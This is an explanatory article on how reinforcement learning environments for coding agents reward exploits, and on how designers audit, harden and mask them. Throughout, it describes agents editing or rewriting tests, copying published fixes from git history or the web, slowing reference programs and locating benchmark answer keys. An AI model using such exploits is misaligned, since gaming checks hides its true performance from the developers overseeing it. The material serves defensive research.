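# Designing reinforcement learning environments that withhold reward from exploits or hide the cues that make them possible

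## How an environment comes to reward the wrong behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and they now use it to teach language models mathematics and programming. A well-documented weakness of the method is that training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine learning systems that surprised their makers, and in many of them the system earned its reward without doing the job. According to the paper, experienced developers have come to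 expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

### A coding agent paid for passing tests

Suppose a developer wants a language model to repair software. The model receives a folder of source code with a bug and a written description of what goes wrong. It can open files, run commands and edit the code. When it has finished, a program runs a set of tests on the result and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails.

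The *environment* is everything the model acts on: the code, the tools and the machine they run on. An *observation* is what the model receives after an action, such as the text of a file or an error message. The *policy* is the model being trained. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability for each possible next action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *verifier* is the program that decides whether a rollout earns reward. Here it is the test suite, though other environments use a second language model.

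Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so developers build them from public records of past repairs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such pipeline. It starts from an accepted pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that is linked to a bug report. The pipeline separates the repair from the added tests, restores the project to its state before the repair, and packages it in an isolated container with a script that runs the tests. The tests must fail on the unrepaired code and pass once the original repair is applied. If they do not, an agent revises the script.

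That check covers only two states of the code, one wrong and one right, but a policy in training will submit thousands of others. The Qwen Team found tests that exercised functions unrelated to the written task, and tests that required a spelling mistake from the original code. Tests like these can reject some correct repairs and reward some wrong ones.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing the intended task, by using a flaw in the reward or the environment. The flaw is called a *loophole*, a particular way of using it is an *exploit*, and a rollout that uses an exploit is a *hack*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper argues that, to the agent, such a flaw is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works",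 and using it is as valid as any other strategy.

A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates, makes the idea precise. Let R be the reward that the verifier pays and R* the reward that a perfect judge of the task would pay. Write J(π) for the average R that a policy π earns, and J*(π) for its average R*. The pair (R, R*) is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

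J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the reward the environment gives and lowers the true reward. The definition requires only that such a π′ exists, whether or not training ever finds it. Whether a reward is hackable also depends on the set of policies considered. A test suite may be safe for policies that can edit only the source code but hackable for policies that can also edit the tests.

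Both versions assume that someone knows what the designer wanted, which can be hard to determine. Leike and colleagues point out that designers have to tell loopholes apart from creative solutions, such as the famous 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo, which was unconventional but which designers would not want to train away. For coding tasks, the usual substitute for that knowledge is a *true pass rate*, the share of rollouts that solve the intended task according to a check that the policy cannot exploit.

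### Flawed rewards and open routes

A loophole can be in the reward or in the rest of the environment. A flawed reward function rewards something other than the task. An open route elsewhere in the environment lets the agent reach the right outcome in a way the designer never meant to allow. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into these two types.

A well-known example of a flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course. In coding environments, a weak test suite can cause the same problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code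 RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. On 11 of them (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference repair, and the share rose to 57.8% with a stronger attacker. The difference showed on an input described in the bug report for only 4 of the 11, so not every such patch is plainly wrong.

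Researchers trained agents to command small armies in the game StarCraft II and rewarded them for winning, which was the outcome the researchers wanted. But the environment left open an unintended way to win. The agents learned to move their units out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle quite competently.

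The exploits typically open to a coding agent are copying leaked answers and editing tests. A verifier that tests only the final code cannot detect how the agent produced it. The Qwen Team reviewed rollouts of one of its models after removing later project history from the environments and disabling network access for tasks that did not need it. Overall, 59.99% of rollouts passed, compared with 41.47% of those that tampered with the evaluation machinery and 72.34% of those that retrieved the finished solution. The retrievals made up 4.32% of all rollouts. These are correlations, and agents may tamper mostly on tasks they cannot solve. Still, the results suggest that cleaning the environment had stopped some known exploits from raising the chance of reward, while retrieving answers still raised it.

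Leike and colleagues draw a related distinction between reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The two distinctions group exploits differently. Editing the tests and looking up the published repair are both open routes, but only editing the tests is tampering, because looking up the repair doesn't affect how the reward is computed.

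The line between flawed rewards and open routes is also blurry. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving the area, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. So the label depends partly on which fix the designer chose, and often both are available. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, uses both. Its verifiers close a route by running the agent's code under a restricted account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward. They also test every new requirement with cases that the previous step's code fails, so that leaving the code unchanged no longer earns reward.

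Researchers disagree about whether a designer can ever fully prevent reward gaming. Leike and colleagues held that a better reward could solve the problem in principle, but they called whether this would work in practice one of the biggest open questions. The Qwen Team considers hacking inevitable under sustained optimization of an imperfect objective, because a verifier that is good enough for today's policy becomes inadequate for a stronger policy.

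### Why training reinforces a hack as strongly as a solution

A single hack does little harm until the training algorithm makes it a habit. The mechanism is easiest to follow in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison. For each task it samples a group of rollouts, the verifier scores them, and a rollout with reward r receives the *advantage*

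A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The algorithm then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. The adjustment is stronger the further A is from zero.

In a group of eight rollouts where three pass, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.29 and each failing one has −0.77. If two of the passing rollouts repaired the bug and the third edited the tests, all three still have r = 1 and an advantage of 1.29, because the only thing about a rollout that enters the formula is its reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that, within a group, the advantage rises strictly with the reward, regardless of any quality that the reward leaves out. An exploit that receives even slightly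 more reward than a real repair is therefore reinforced more strongly.

For a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, where p is the share of the group that passes.

| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

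On a hard task, then, a lone passing rollout gets the largest push, even if it passed by a hack. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, attributes this effect to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. Common hacks also penalize honest attempts that fail. If six rollouts in the group hack the tests and two try the real task and fail, the two honest ones each receive −1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the lone pass gets 0.875 instead of 2.65, but a hack and a repair in the same group still get equal values. The original GRPO objective can also favor the hack because it averages over the tokens of each rollout. At equal advantage, a short rollout gets more push per token than a long one, and exploits are often shorter than repairs.

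Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the effects of this "reward symmetry between hacking and legitimate solving". They trained two small language models, of about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the test function, but did not prompt them to use it. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. For roughly the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own code could not pass. They then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with versions that checked nothing, and this behavior came to dominate. Both models followed this sequence across five random seeds.

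Wu and Tang attribute the relapse to the scarcity of reward for honest solutions, and two experiments support this explanation. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving honestly, although the smaller model, which solved fewer problems, still relapsed. When they limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update, hacking took over sooner in both models. They deliberately made hacking possible and do not claim that production systems work this way.

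*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how far the reward a model receives can diverge from the true reward. In a short GRPO run of 320 sampled responses, the share that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. Hacks already made up 56.2% of the starting model's accepted answers, so the experiment shows how fast GRPO amplifies an existing exploit but provides little evidence about how a policy first finds one.

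### Two proposals from 2016 and the order of a designer's work

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of reward hacking with ten suggestions for preventing it, which they called preliminary. Two apply directly to building an environment.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests adversarial reward functions because the agent under training may be powerful and will use any way it can find to get reward, while the reward function is "a static object that has no way of responding". The paper proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that explores the environment and looks for situations that the trained system rates as high in reward but a human would label as low. It compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes. The checking agent would have to be more powerful "in a somewhat subtle sense" than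 the agent it checks, and the paper does not explain how to achieve this.

Adversarial blinding limits what the agent can learn about its environment. Earlier research had used adversarial training to make a network ignore a chosen variable. Amodei and colleagues suggested using the technique to keep an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, which would make the reward difficult to hack. In the strict version, the agent would have no mutual information with the hidden part of the environment, meaning that its state would give no clue to that part. A milder version would only penalize such information. They called the idea "cross-validation for agents", after the practice of testing a model on data held out of training.

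The paper gives each of the two proposals one short paragraph and reports no experiments on them. The experiment it recommends for reward hacking is about agents that distort their own perception.

Designers now begin before training by searching the environment for loopholes, often with a model that attacks the verifier much as the reward agent of 2016 would have done. They then hide or remove what the exploits need, which is called *masking*, and may also try to hide information about the reward from the policy. A stronger policy can still find exploits that nobody foresaw, which is why the Qwen Team says it monitors rollouts during training even in environments it has already cleaned. When a monitor flags a hack, the designer can withhold the reward from that rollout or repair the environment to stop the exploit. Any of these measures can also reduce honest performance. Cutting network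 access prevents the policy from looking up a published fix but would also make some legitimate tasks unsolvable, and a monitor that mistakes an honest fix for a hack can teach the policy to avoid honest fixes.

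## Searching an environment for loopholes before training

A designer who waits for training to reveal a loophole usually finds it after the algorithm has begun to reinforce its use. Researchers have therefore searched thousands of tasks for loopholes before training, by instructing models to earn the reward without doing the task. The results give some idea of how many loopholes an ordinary environment contains.

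### How often audits find exploitable tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for loopholes in 1,968 command-line agent tasks from five collections. They gave three frontier models the description of each task, but not the verifier's code, and asked them to pass the verifier by a shortcut. After a judge model discarded the rollouts that had solved the task honestly, hacks remained on 323 tasks (16%), many of which had several separate loopholes. One task asked for a virtual display, and agents passed it by faking the software packages, the running process or the program that reports the screen size.

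*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the first paper's, reports the same 3,632 hacks but on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The two papers' counts of hackable tasks differ only for the Terminal-Bench collections, 85 in the earlier paper and 171 in the later one, so the rate for those collections is uncertain.

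An attacker that can read the verifier finds far more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages. The agent first maps every point where the evaluator handles something that a model under test controls. It then checks the design for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had collected from past incidents:

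- the model and the evaluator share an environment
- the answers are within the model's reach
- the evaluator runs code that the model supplies
- the evaluator trusts output that the model can influence
- the model has permissions it doesn't need
- text in the model's answer can manipulate a judge model
- the check matches strings too loosely
- the scoring logic has gaps

Finally, the agent builds an exploit and runs it through the official evaluation, using only the information and actions available to a model being evaluated. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. One of the nine was the 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, where Zhong and colleagues had counted 13 hackable tasks. Flaws in the machinery that tasks share explain much of the difference between the two results, because one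 such flaw can make every task hackable. These figures come from benchmarks, so they do not show how common such flaws are in training sets.

Deliberate attacks show what a task permits, but Rajan also examined what tests had actually rewarded, using public collections of successful rollouts that developers use as training data. The first collection came from a set of programming tasks called SWE-smith, and its developers had kept each rollout because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference repairs, and 19.4% gave a different answer on an input described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different ordering of results. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong, and the same method gave 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from Open-SWE-Traces, though no person labeled these cases. The rates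 are well below those from deliberate attacks, but the tests had passed every patch that the model judged wrong.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated both the search for loopholes and their repair by giving language models three roles. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. A fixer changes the verifier to reject what the hacker did, and a solver does the task honestly to check that the verifier still accepts real work.

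1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the loop leaves the task out, since it would have no way to tell whether a later repair had broken it.
2. The hacker attacks the verifier up to three times, with summaries of its earlier failures to hand. If all three attempts fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
3. The fixer reads the successful hack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier. It may instead declare that the hacker had solved the task legitimately.
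4. The solver attempts the patched task once. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch and returns to step 2. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure for another try.

The loop allows ten such rounds. The solver protects honest work, and the hacker's next attack tests whether the patch holds.

Rajan's results show why these checks should run the code instead of relying on a model's judgment. When the attacker did not see the reference repair, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that repair. Of the 105 model-written repair tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference repair, 65 (61.9%) failed, so they would have rejected correct work. In one run, a judge model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running those tests against the exploits confirmed only one of those repairs.

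Zhong and colleagues added two features that widen the search. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's code, which a policy in training normally cannot do. In KernelBench tasks, an agent writes a fast program for a graphics processor and earns reward according to its speed relative to a reference program. With this access, the hacker slowed the reference down on one task instead of speeding up its own program, and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No attacker found this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task without access to the verifier's code. The second feature is a shared pool of repairs for tasks that use the same evaluation code. The final verifier for the KernelBench task that the researchers tested contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own loop.

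The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tested its output with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, the success rate of attacks fell from 76% to 0% when the attacker had no hints, and from 62% to 0% when it followed published exploit strategies. However, the resulting verifier also rejected every legitimate solution. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference program that never used the standard method for loading custom code. The fixer disabled that method along with the exploits, and the reference program still passed.

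Calling the fixer once more, with a rejected honest solution as an example, restored the acceptance rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 98%, and the attacks still failed. But relaxing a verifier can reopen loopholes. When the researchers made the same change to the fifth-round verifier, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 0% to 61%.

A model served as the solver on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with more modest results. Attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, and attacks based on published strategies fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a regression program, for instance, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked hacks that faked convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that had changed the objective. Some loopholes could not be fixed within the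 verifier. In a task about securely erasing a file, for example, secure and ordinary deletion left the same visible state in the container.

### Isolating the grader and checking each repair

Patching the verifier achieves little if the agent can alter the rest of the evaluation system. Wang and colleagues patched their benchmarks once and then let BenchJack attack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but only four patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The more resistant benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the evaluator. On four such benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The researchers concluded that the weaker designs needed rebuilding.

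In many environments, the tests run in the container where the agent has worked, so anything the agent changed there can affect the result. Zeng and colleagues therefore isolate grading before the loop begins. Their system first runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files it changes, and uses that record to list the expected outputs. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only the listed outputs into a fresh container that holds the verifier. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. The fixer can later remove unnecessary files, which may carry exploits into the fresh container.

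Each patch must then pass three stages. First, a reviewing model compares the old and new versions and blocks patches that weaken the checks, hide the tests or change what counts as completing the task. Second, in solution replay, the system runs a stored collection of honest solutions against the patched verifier and requires every one to pass. Finally, a fresh solver attempts the task from the original instructions alone, without seeing the reference solution or the verifier's code. Because the solver cannot fit its work to the checks, its success is evidence that an ordinary agent can still find an acceptable solution. If the solver passes and the system can replay its work, the system adds that solution to the collection.

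On a task to build an image classifier, the fixer blocked an exploit that looked up answers by file name, but also shortened the list of outputs. All 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote a correct program that depended on a file the fixer had dropped from the list, so the program failed in the grading container and the system rejected the patch. On its next try, the fixer restored the file and kept the new defense.

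Removing all three checks lowered the success rate of honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench from 91.2% to 71.2%. Removing only replay lowered it to 87.6%. Removing only the fresh solver did not lower it (91.5%), so the evidence that this check protects honest work comes from individual cases such as the classifier. Removing all three checks also made attacks slightly harder, because the verifier then rejected more solutions of every kind, including hacks.

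### Whether a weaker model can protect against a stronger one

A designer must harden an environment with today's models, but the policy may become more capable during training. To imitate this gap, Zeng and colleagues ran 15 rounds of the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna, or with GPT-5.6 Terra on KernelBench, and then attacked the resulting environments with three stronger models. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which one of these, Claude Opus 5, succeeded. Each cell gives the rate for the original environment, then after isolation alone, then after the full loop. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

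| Environments | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 100.0 → 98.1 |

A weaker model can thus protect substantially against a stronger attacker that cannot read the verifier, and a policy in training usually cannot. It protects much less against an attacker that has the verifier's code. Isolation provided nearly all of the protection on KernelBench, while on the other two collections the loop roughly halved the attack success that remained after isolation.

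Part of the explanation is that the weaker hacker had information the stronger attacker lacked. When the researchers withheld the verifier's code from Luna, Opus 5, which also lacked the code, succeeded in 25.8% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench, compared with 12.1% when Luna had the code. Repeated attack and repair also worked better than a single repair based on a fixed batch of attacks. The full loop was cheap, with estimated model costs of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench.

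The choice of tasks probably makes the method look better than it is. The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were all ones Luna could solve and hack, so the comparison leaves out tasks whose loopholes only a stronger model can find, which would be the hardest test of weak-to-strong hardening. Success rates per attempt also don't show how many tasks can still be hacked. Across the three collections, Opus 5 could at first hack 295 tasks without hints or the verifier's code. After hardening, 201 of them (68.1%) withstood three attempts, and the other 94 could still be hacked.

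### What a clean search proves

A search that ends without a hack shows only that this attacker, with this access and this number of attempts, found no exploit. Three failed attempts are weak evidence that an exploit is rare, since an attacker that succeeds 63% of the time will still fail three independent attempts about once in twenty tries. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the designer would need about 3,000 attempts without a hack. Training easily produces that many rollouts. An exploit that the policy samples once in a hundred rollouts will appear in nearly half of all groups of 64, and on a hard task GRPO reinforces a lone passing rollout most strongly.

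Stopping rules have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues ran one version of their KernelBench loop without verifier access or shared repairs, and it labeled the test task robust after two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro still hacked the resulting verifier in 20% of attempts without hints and 52% with them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of attempts without hints, the same rate as against the original verifier. The full version had the opposite problem, because its hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds even though every attack by the outside models had failed since the eighth.

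Zeng and colleagues use a stricter rule: three failed attacks end the loop only if it has already accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version earned the target reward. Even so, on a KernelBench task the loop made five repairs and stopped after three failed attacks, and Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the computation to a processor that the timer did not measure. Attacks by a model not involved in the hardening are therefore better evidence than the loop's own label, though they can still miss exploits.

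In Rajan's first audit, using a stronger model as the attacker more than doubled the rate of hackable tasks found. Which tasks are found also depends partly on luck. In three runs with the same stronger attacker, Rajan found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks out of 49, but 35 different ones in total. A designer who runs the search only once will therefore miss some loopholes that the same model could have found.

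Other kinds of search can find loopholes that an attacking agent misses. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent told to cheat the graders failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also took the correct outputs of 40 tasks, corrupted them by, for example, scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. This method needs no language model and directly tests whether a grader can distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, but it covers only the corruptions that the designer thought to try.

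The hardest loopholes to find in advance are those that the policy will find only after further training. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the policy will tend to think of the same exploits, so it is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. This argument is weaker once training has changed the policy. Wu and Tang's models at first rewrote the tests unsuccessfully and only later produced versions that passed, so a search with the starting model might have recorded mostly failed attempts. Zhong and colleagues recommend updating the hacker periodically, which a designer could do using saved versions of the policy. Both hardening studies tested their verifiers against models prompted to attack, but neither trained a policy in a hardened environment, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

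### Predicting when hacking will take over

Some loopholes are likely to survive the search, so it helps to know how long training can continue before hacks dominate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. In its experiments, how often the starting model hacked did not reliably predict onset. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach it, while others that rarely hacked at first discovered the exploit and quickly came to use it more often.

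Their simulator, SimHack, tracks behavior instead of the model's parameters. For every task it stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, with starting values that come from rollouts of the untrained policy. At each simulated step it draws outcomes for the tasks in the training schedule and then updates the probabilities for all tasks. In simplified form the update is

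S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B),

where S(t) is the table of probabilities at step t, B is the batch of simulated outcomes, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds new ones, including the effect that reinforcing a hack on one task has on other tasks. SimHack learns both from records of real training runs, in which it weights each outcome by its advantage as GRPO does. Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times.

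Deng and colleagues tested the simulator on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as tests that the policy could overwrite. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for eight training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85. For comparison, they used five real runs of each setup to predict its remaining runs, which gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. This shows how much onset varies between runs of the same setup.

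In the experiments, sampling more rollouts per task can also make the onset of hacking earlier, probably because a rare exploit has more chances to appear. Training on easy tasks first had a similar effect, perhaps because it leaves the hard tasks for the end, when few correct rollouts compete with the hacks. The researchers then used SimHack to choose four task orderings and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of honest correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

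These forecasts cover only loopholes that the designer already knows about, because SimHack needs reference runs on the same pool of tasks in which a detector has labeled the hacks. A designer with such labels would often do better to repair the loophole. The forecast is most useful when a repair is slow or impossible, because it can help the designer choose a training setup and decide when to stop training.

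## Hiding or removing what an exploit needs

Every exploit depends on some feature of the environment, such as a copy of the answer, a test file the agent can edit, or a connection to the site where the maintainers published their fix. Masking takes that feature away, so the exploit fails even if the agent still tries it. A designer can delete the feature, lock it so the agent can read but not change it, or move it out of the agent's reach. Honest programmers use many of the same features, so masking can also make legitimate tasks harder.

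### Answers left in version history and build files

Coding tasks built from public repairs are especially prone to leaks, because the answer already exists in a later version of the same project. Most projects use Git, a version-control system that stores every saved change, or *commit*, with a snapshot of all the files. When a designer resets a copy of the project to the commit before the repair, its stored history may still contain the repair. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (2026), by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, lists mining this local history as its first example of a hack on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a blog post about a paper of the same name by Zheng and colleagues, Vaughan (2026) reports that some models went almost directly to the commit with the solution and barely looked at the code.

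Resetting the project or deleting its newer branches is not enough to remove the later commits. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a branch is only a named pointer to a commit. When someone moves or deletes the pointer, the commit stays in Git's storage until a cleanup routine discards it. By default, that routine keeps recent commits and any still listed in Git's log of past pointer positions. The designer therefore has to remove the later commits from storage as well as the names that lead to them.

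In *MiMo-V2.6*, the technical report on its latest models, the Chinese technology company Xiaomi says it keeps the commit history up to and including the starting commit and removes everything later (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026). Deleting the entire history would be simpler, but programmers read old commits to learn why the code looks the way it does. Removing the later commits does little to hinder honest work, since a programmer fixing the bug at the time would not have had them either.

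Validating a task by applying the reference repair can also leave behind files that could reveal the solution. Xiaomi removes build logs, verifier outputs, leftover patches and compiled files, and cleans caches, including those outside the project folder. It keeps third-party libraries because the agent needs them to rebuild the project without a network connection, and removing them could make the task unsolvable.

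The task description can also leak the solution. When a repair has no adequate bug report, Xiaomi has a language model write one from the reference repair and instructs it to leave out implementation details that could reveal the solution. But a description that omits too much may not specify what the tests require.

### Network access to published fixes

Removing the answer from the container does not help much if the agent can download it. In Xiaomi's examples of hacked repair tasks, some agents installed a newer release of the package they were supposed to fix and read its source. Others downloaded the repaired file, copied the current version of the whole project, or looked up the discussion of the original fix. Xiaomi now isolates each container from the network, which blocks access to published fixes and newer package versions.

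*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Cursor, 2026) indicates how much agents rely on such access. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models, had an auditor model read 731 rollouts of Claude Opus 4.8 and judge whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. The auditor was not told which rollouts had passed. According to Gui's summary of the study, in most of its successful repairs one frontier model retrieved the published fix instead of deriving it, and sealing the project history and the web lowered the score substantially. The score of Cursor's model Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Hacks may not account for all of that drop, because an agent without the web also loses legitimate help such as documentation.

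Isolation is harder when a task involves online services. For its office tasks, Xiaomi built local imitations of the software that reproduce the supported operations, output formats and error messages. An imitation takes work to build, but it avoids network delays and service limits, and the designer can reset it after every rollout.

Some tasks require web access. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well an agent finds information online. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. A designer can block particular sites for a task like this, but blocking the whole network would make the task impossible as well as preventing the exploit.

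Masking cannot remove an answer the model remembers from earlier training. Gui counts such recall as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the rollout begins. A designer who wants to measure skill instead of memory needs tasks with unpublished solutions.

### Tests that the agent can see or edit

Tests help honest programmers by showing exactly what the code must do and revealing mistakes when run, but they also show a dishonest agent what it has to fake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured both effects by varying agents' access to the tests.

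Their method makes hacks easy to count. They had a language model alter the tests in existing coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so that the tests conflicted with the written task. In one version the model changed a single expected result, and in the other it added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unfixed code could still pass. They told the agents to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so any rollout that passed must have been a hack. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

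Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini then compared this open setting with two restricted ones. The results show a clear tradeoff:

| Access to tests | Hacks on the impossible tasks | Performance on the ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | Baseline |
| Read only | Fewer, because edits no longer work | Close to the baseline |
| Hidden | Almost none | Lower |

In the read-only setting, the scoring program undid any changes to the tests before running them. This worked especially well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1. More than 79% of the hacks by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had consisted mainly of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of exploits, including code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. Making the tests read-only does not stop that exploit, because the agent only needs to read the test.

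Hiding the tests blocks both kinds of exploit. An impossible test demands something that the written task rules out, so an agent that cannot see the test has almost no way to pass it. The low hack rate therefore shows that hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents would still have cheated if they could.

Feedback involves a similar tradeoff. When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their hack rate on the contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%. Limiting feedback could therefore reduce hacking somewhat, while slightly lowering the pass rate on ordinary tasks.

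These models date from 2025, and the tradeoff may differ for current ones. Cursor's newer figures are about retrieving published answers, so they do not update the comparison of test access. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where feasible. Read-only access preserves more honest performance than hiding the tests, but it suits verifiers that an agent cannot satisfy just by knowing the expected answers.

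A verifier's checks may not need to be hidden if they are specific enough. Xiaomi trains its models on security tasks in which the agent must reproduce a known software flaw. The verifier accepts a solution only if the program fails in the recorded way at the recorded place, and the task description gives both. The agent knows what the verifier checks, but that knowledge mostly helps it do the task. An earlier benchmark, CyberGym, withheld the compiled program, but Xiaomi supplies it because a real researcher would run the program to study it.

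### A grader that shares the agent's workspace

Grading in a fresh container, as Zeng and colleagues did before running their hacker-fixer loop, keeps the agent away from the programs the tests rely on. However, it can leave behind a file that an honest solution needs.

Isolation also hides evidence from the grader. The final files may not show whether an agent wrote a repair or copied it. Xiaomi accepts some exposure in return for more information on a subset of its coding tasks. There, a grading agent enters the environment of each rollout, inspects the code and the record of the work, and gives one score for the solution and another for the agent's behavior. The reward is

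R = (test result) × (solution score) × (behavior score),

where the test result is 1 or 0. A rollout that fails the tests gets nothing however highly the grading agent rates it. An agent that managed to influence the grader would still have to pass the tests, so this formula limits what it could gain.

Rollouts should not share a workspace, because one could leave an answer for the next. In Xiaomi's office environments, every rollout runs in its own sandbox, a closed-off copy of the environment that the system can restore to a fixed initial state.

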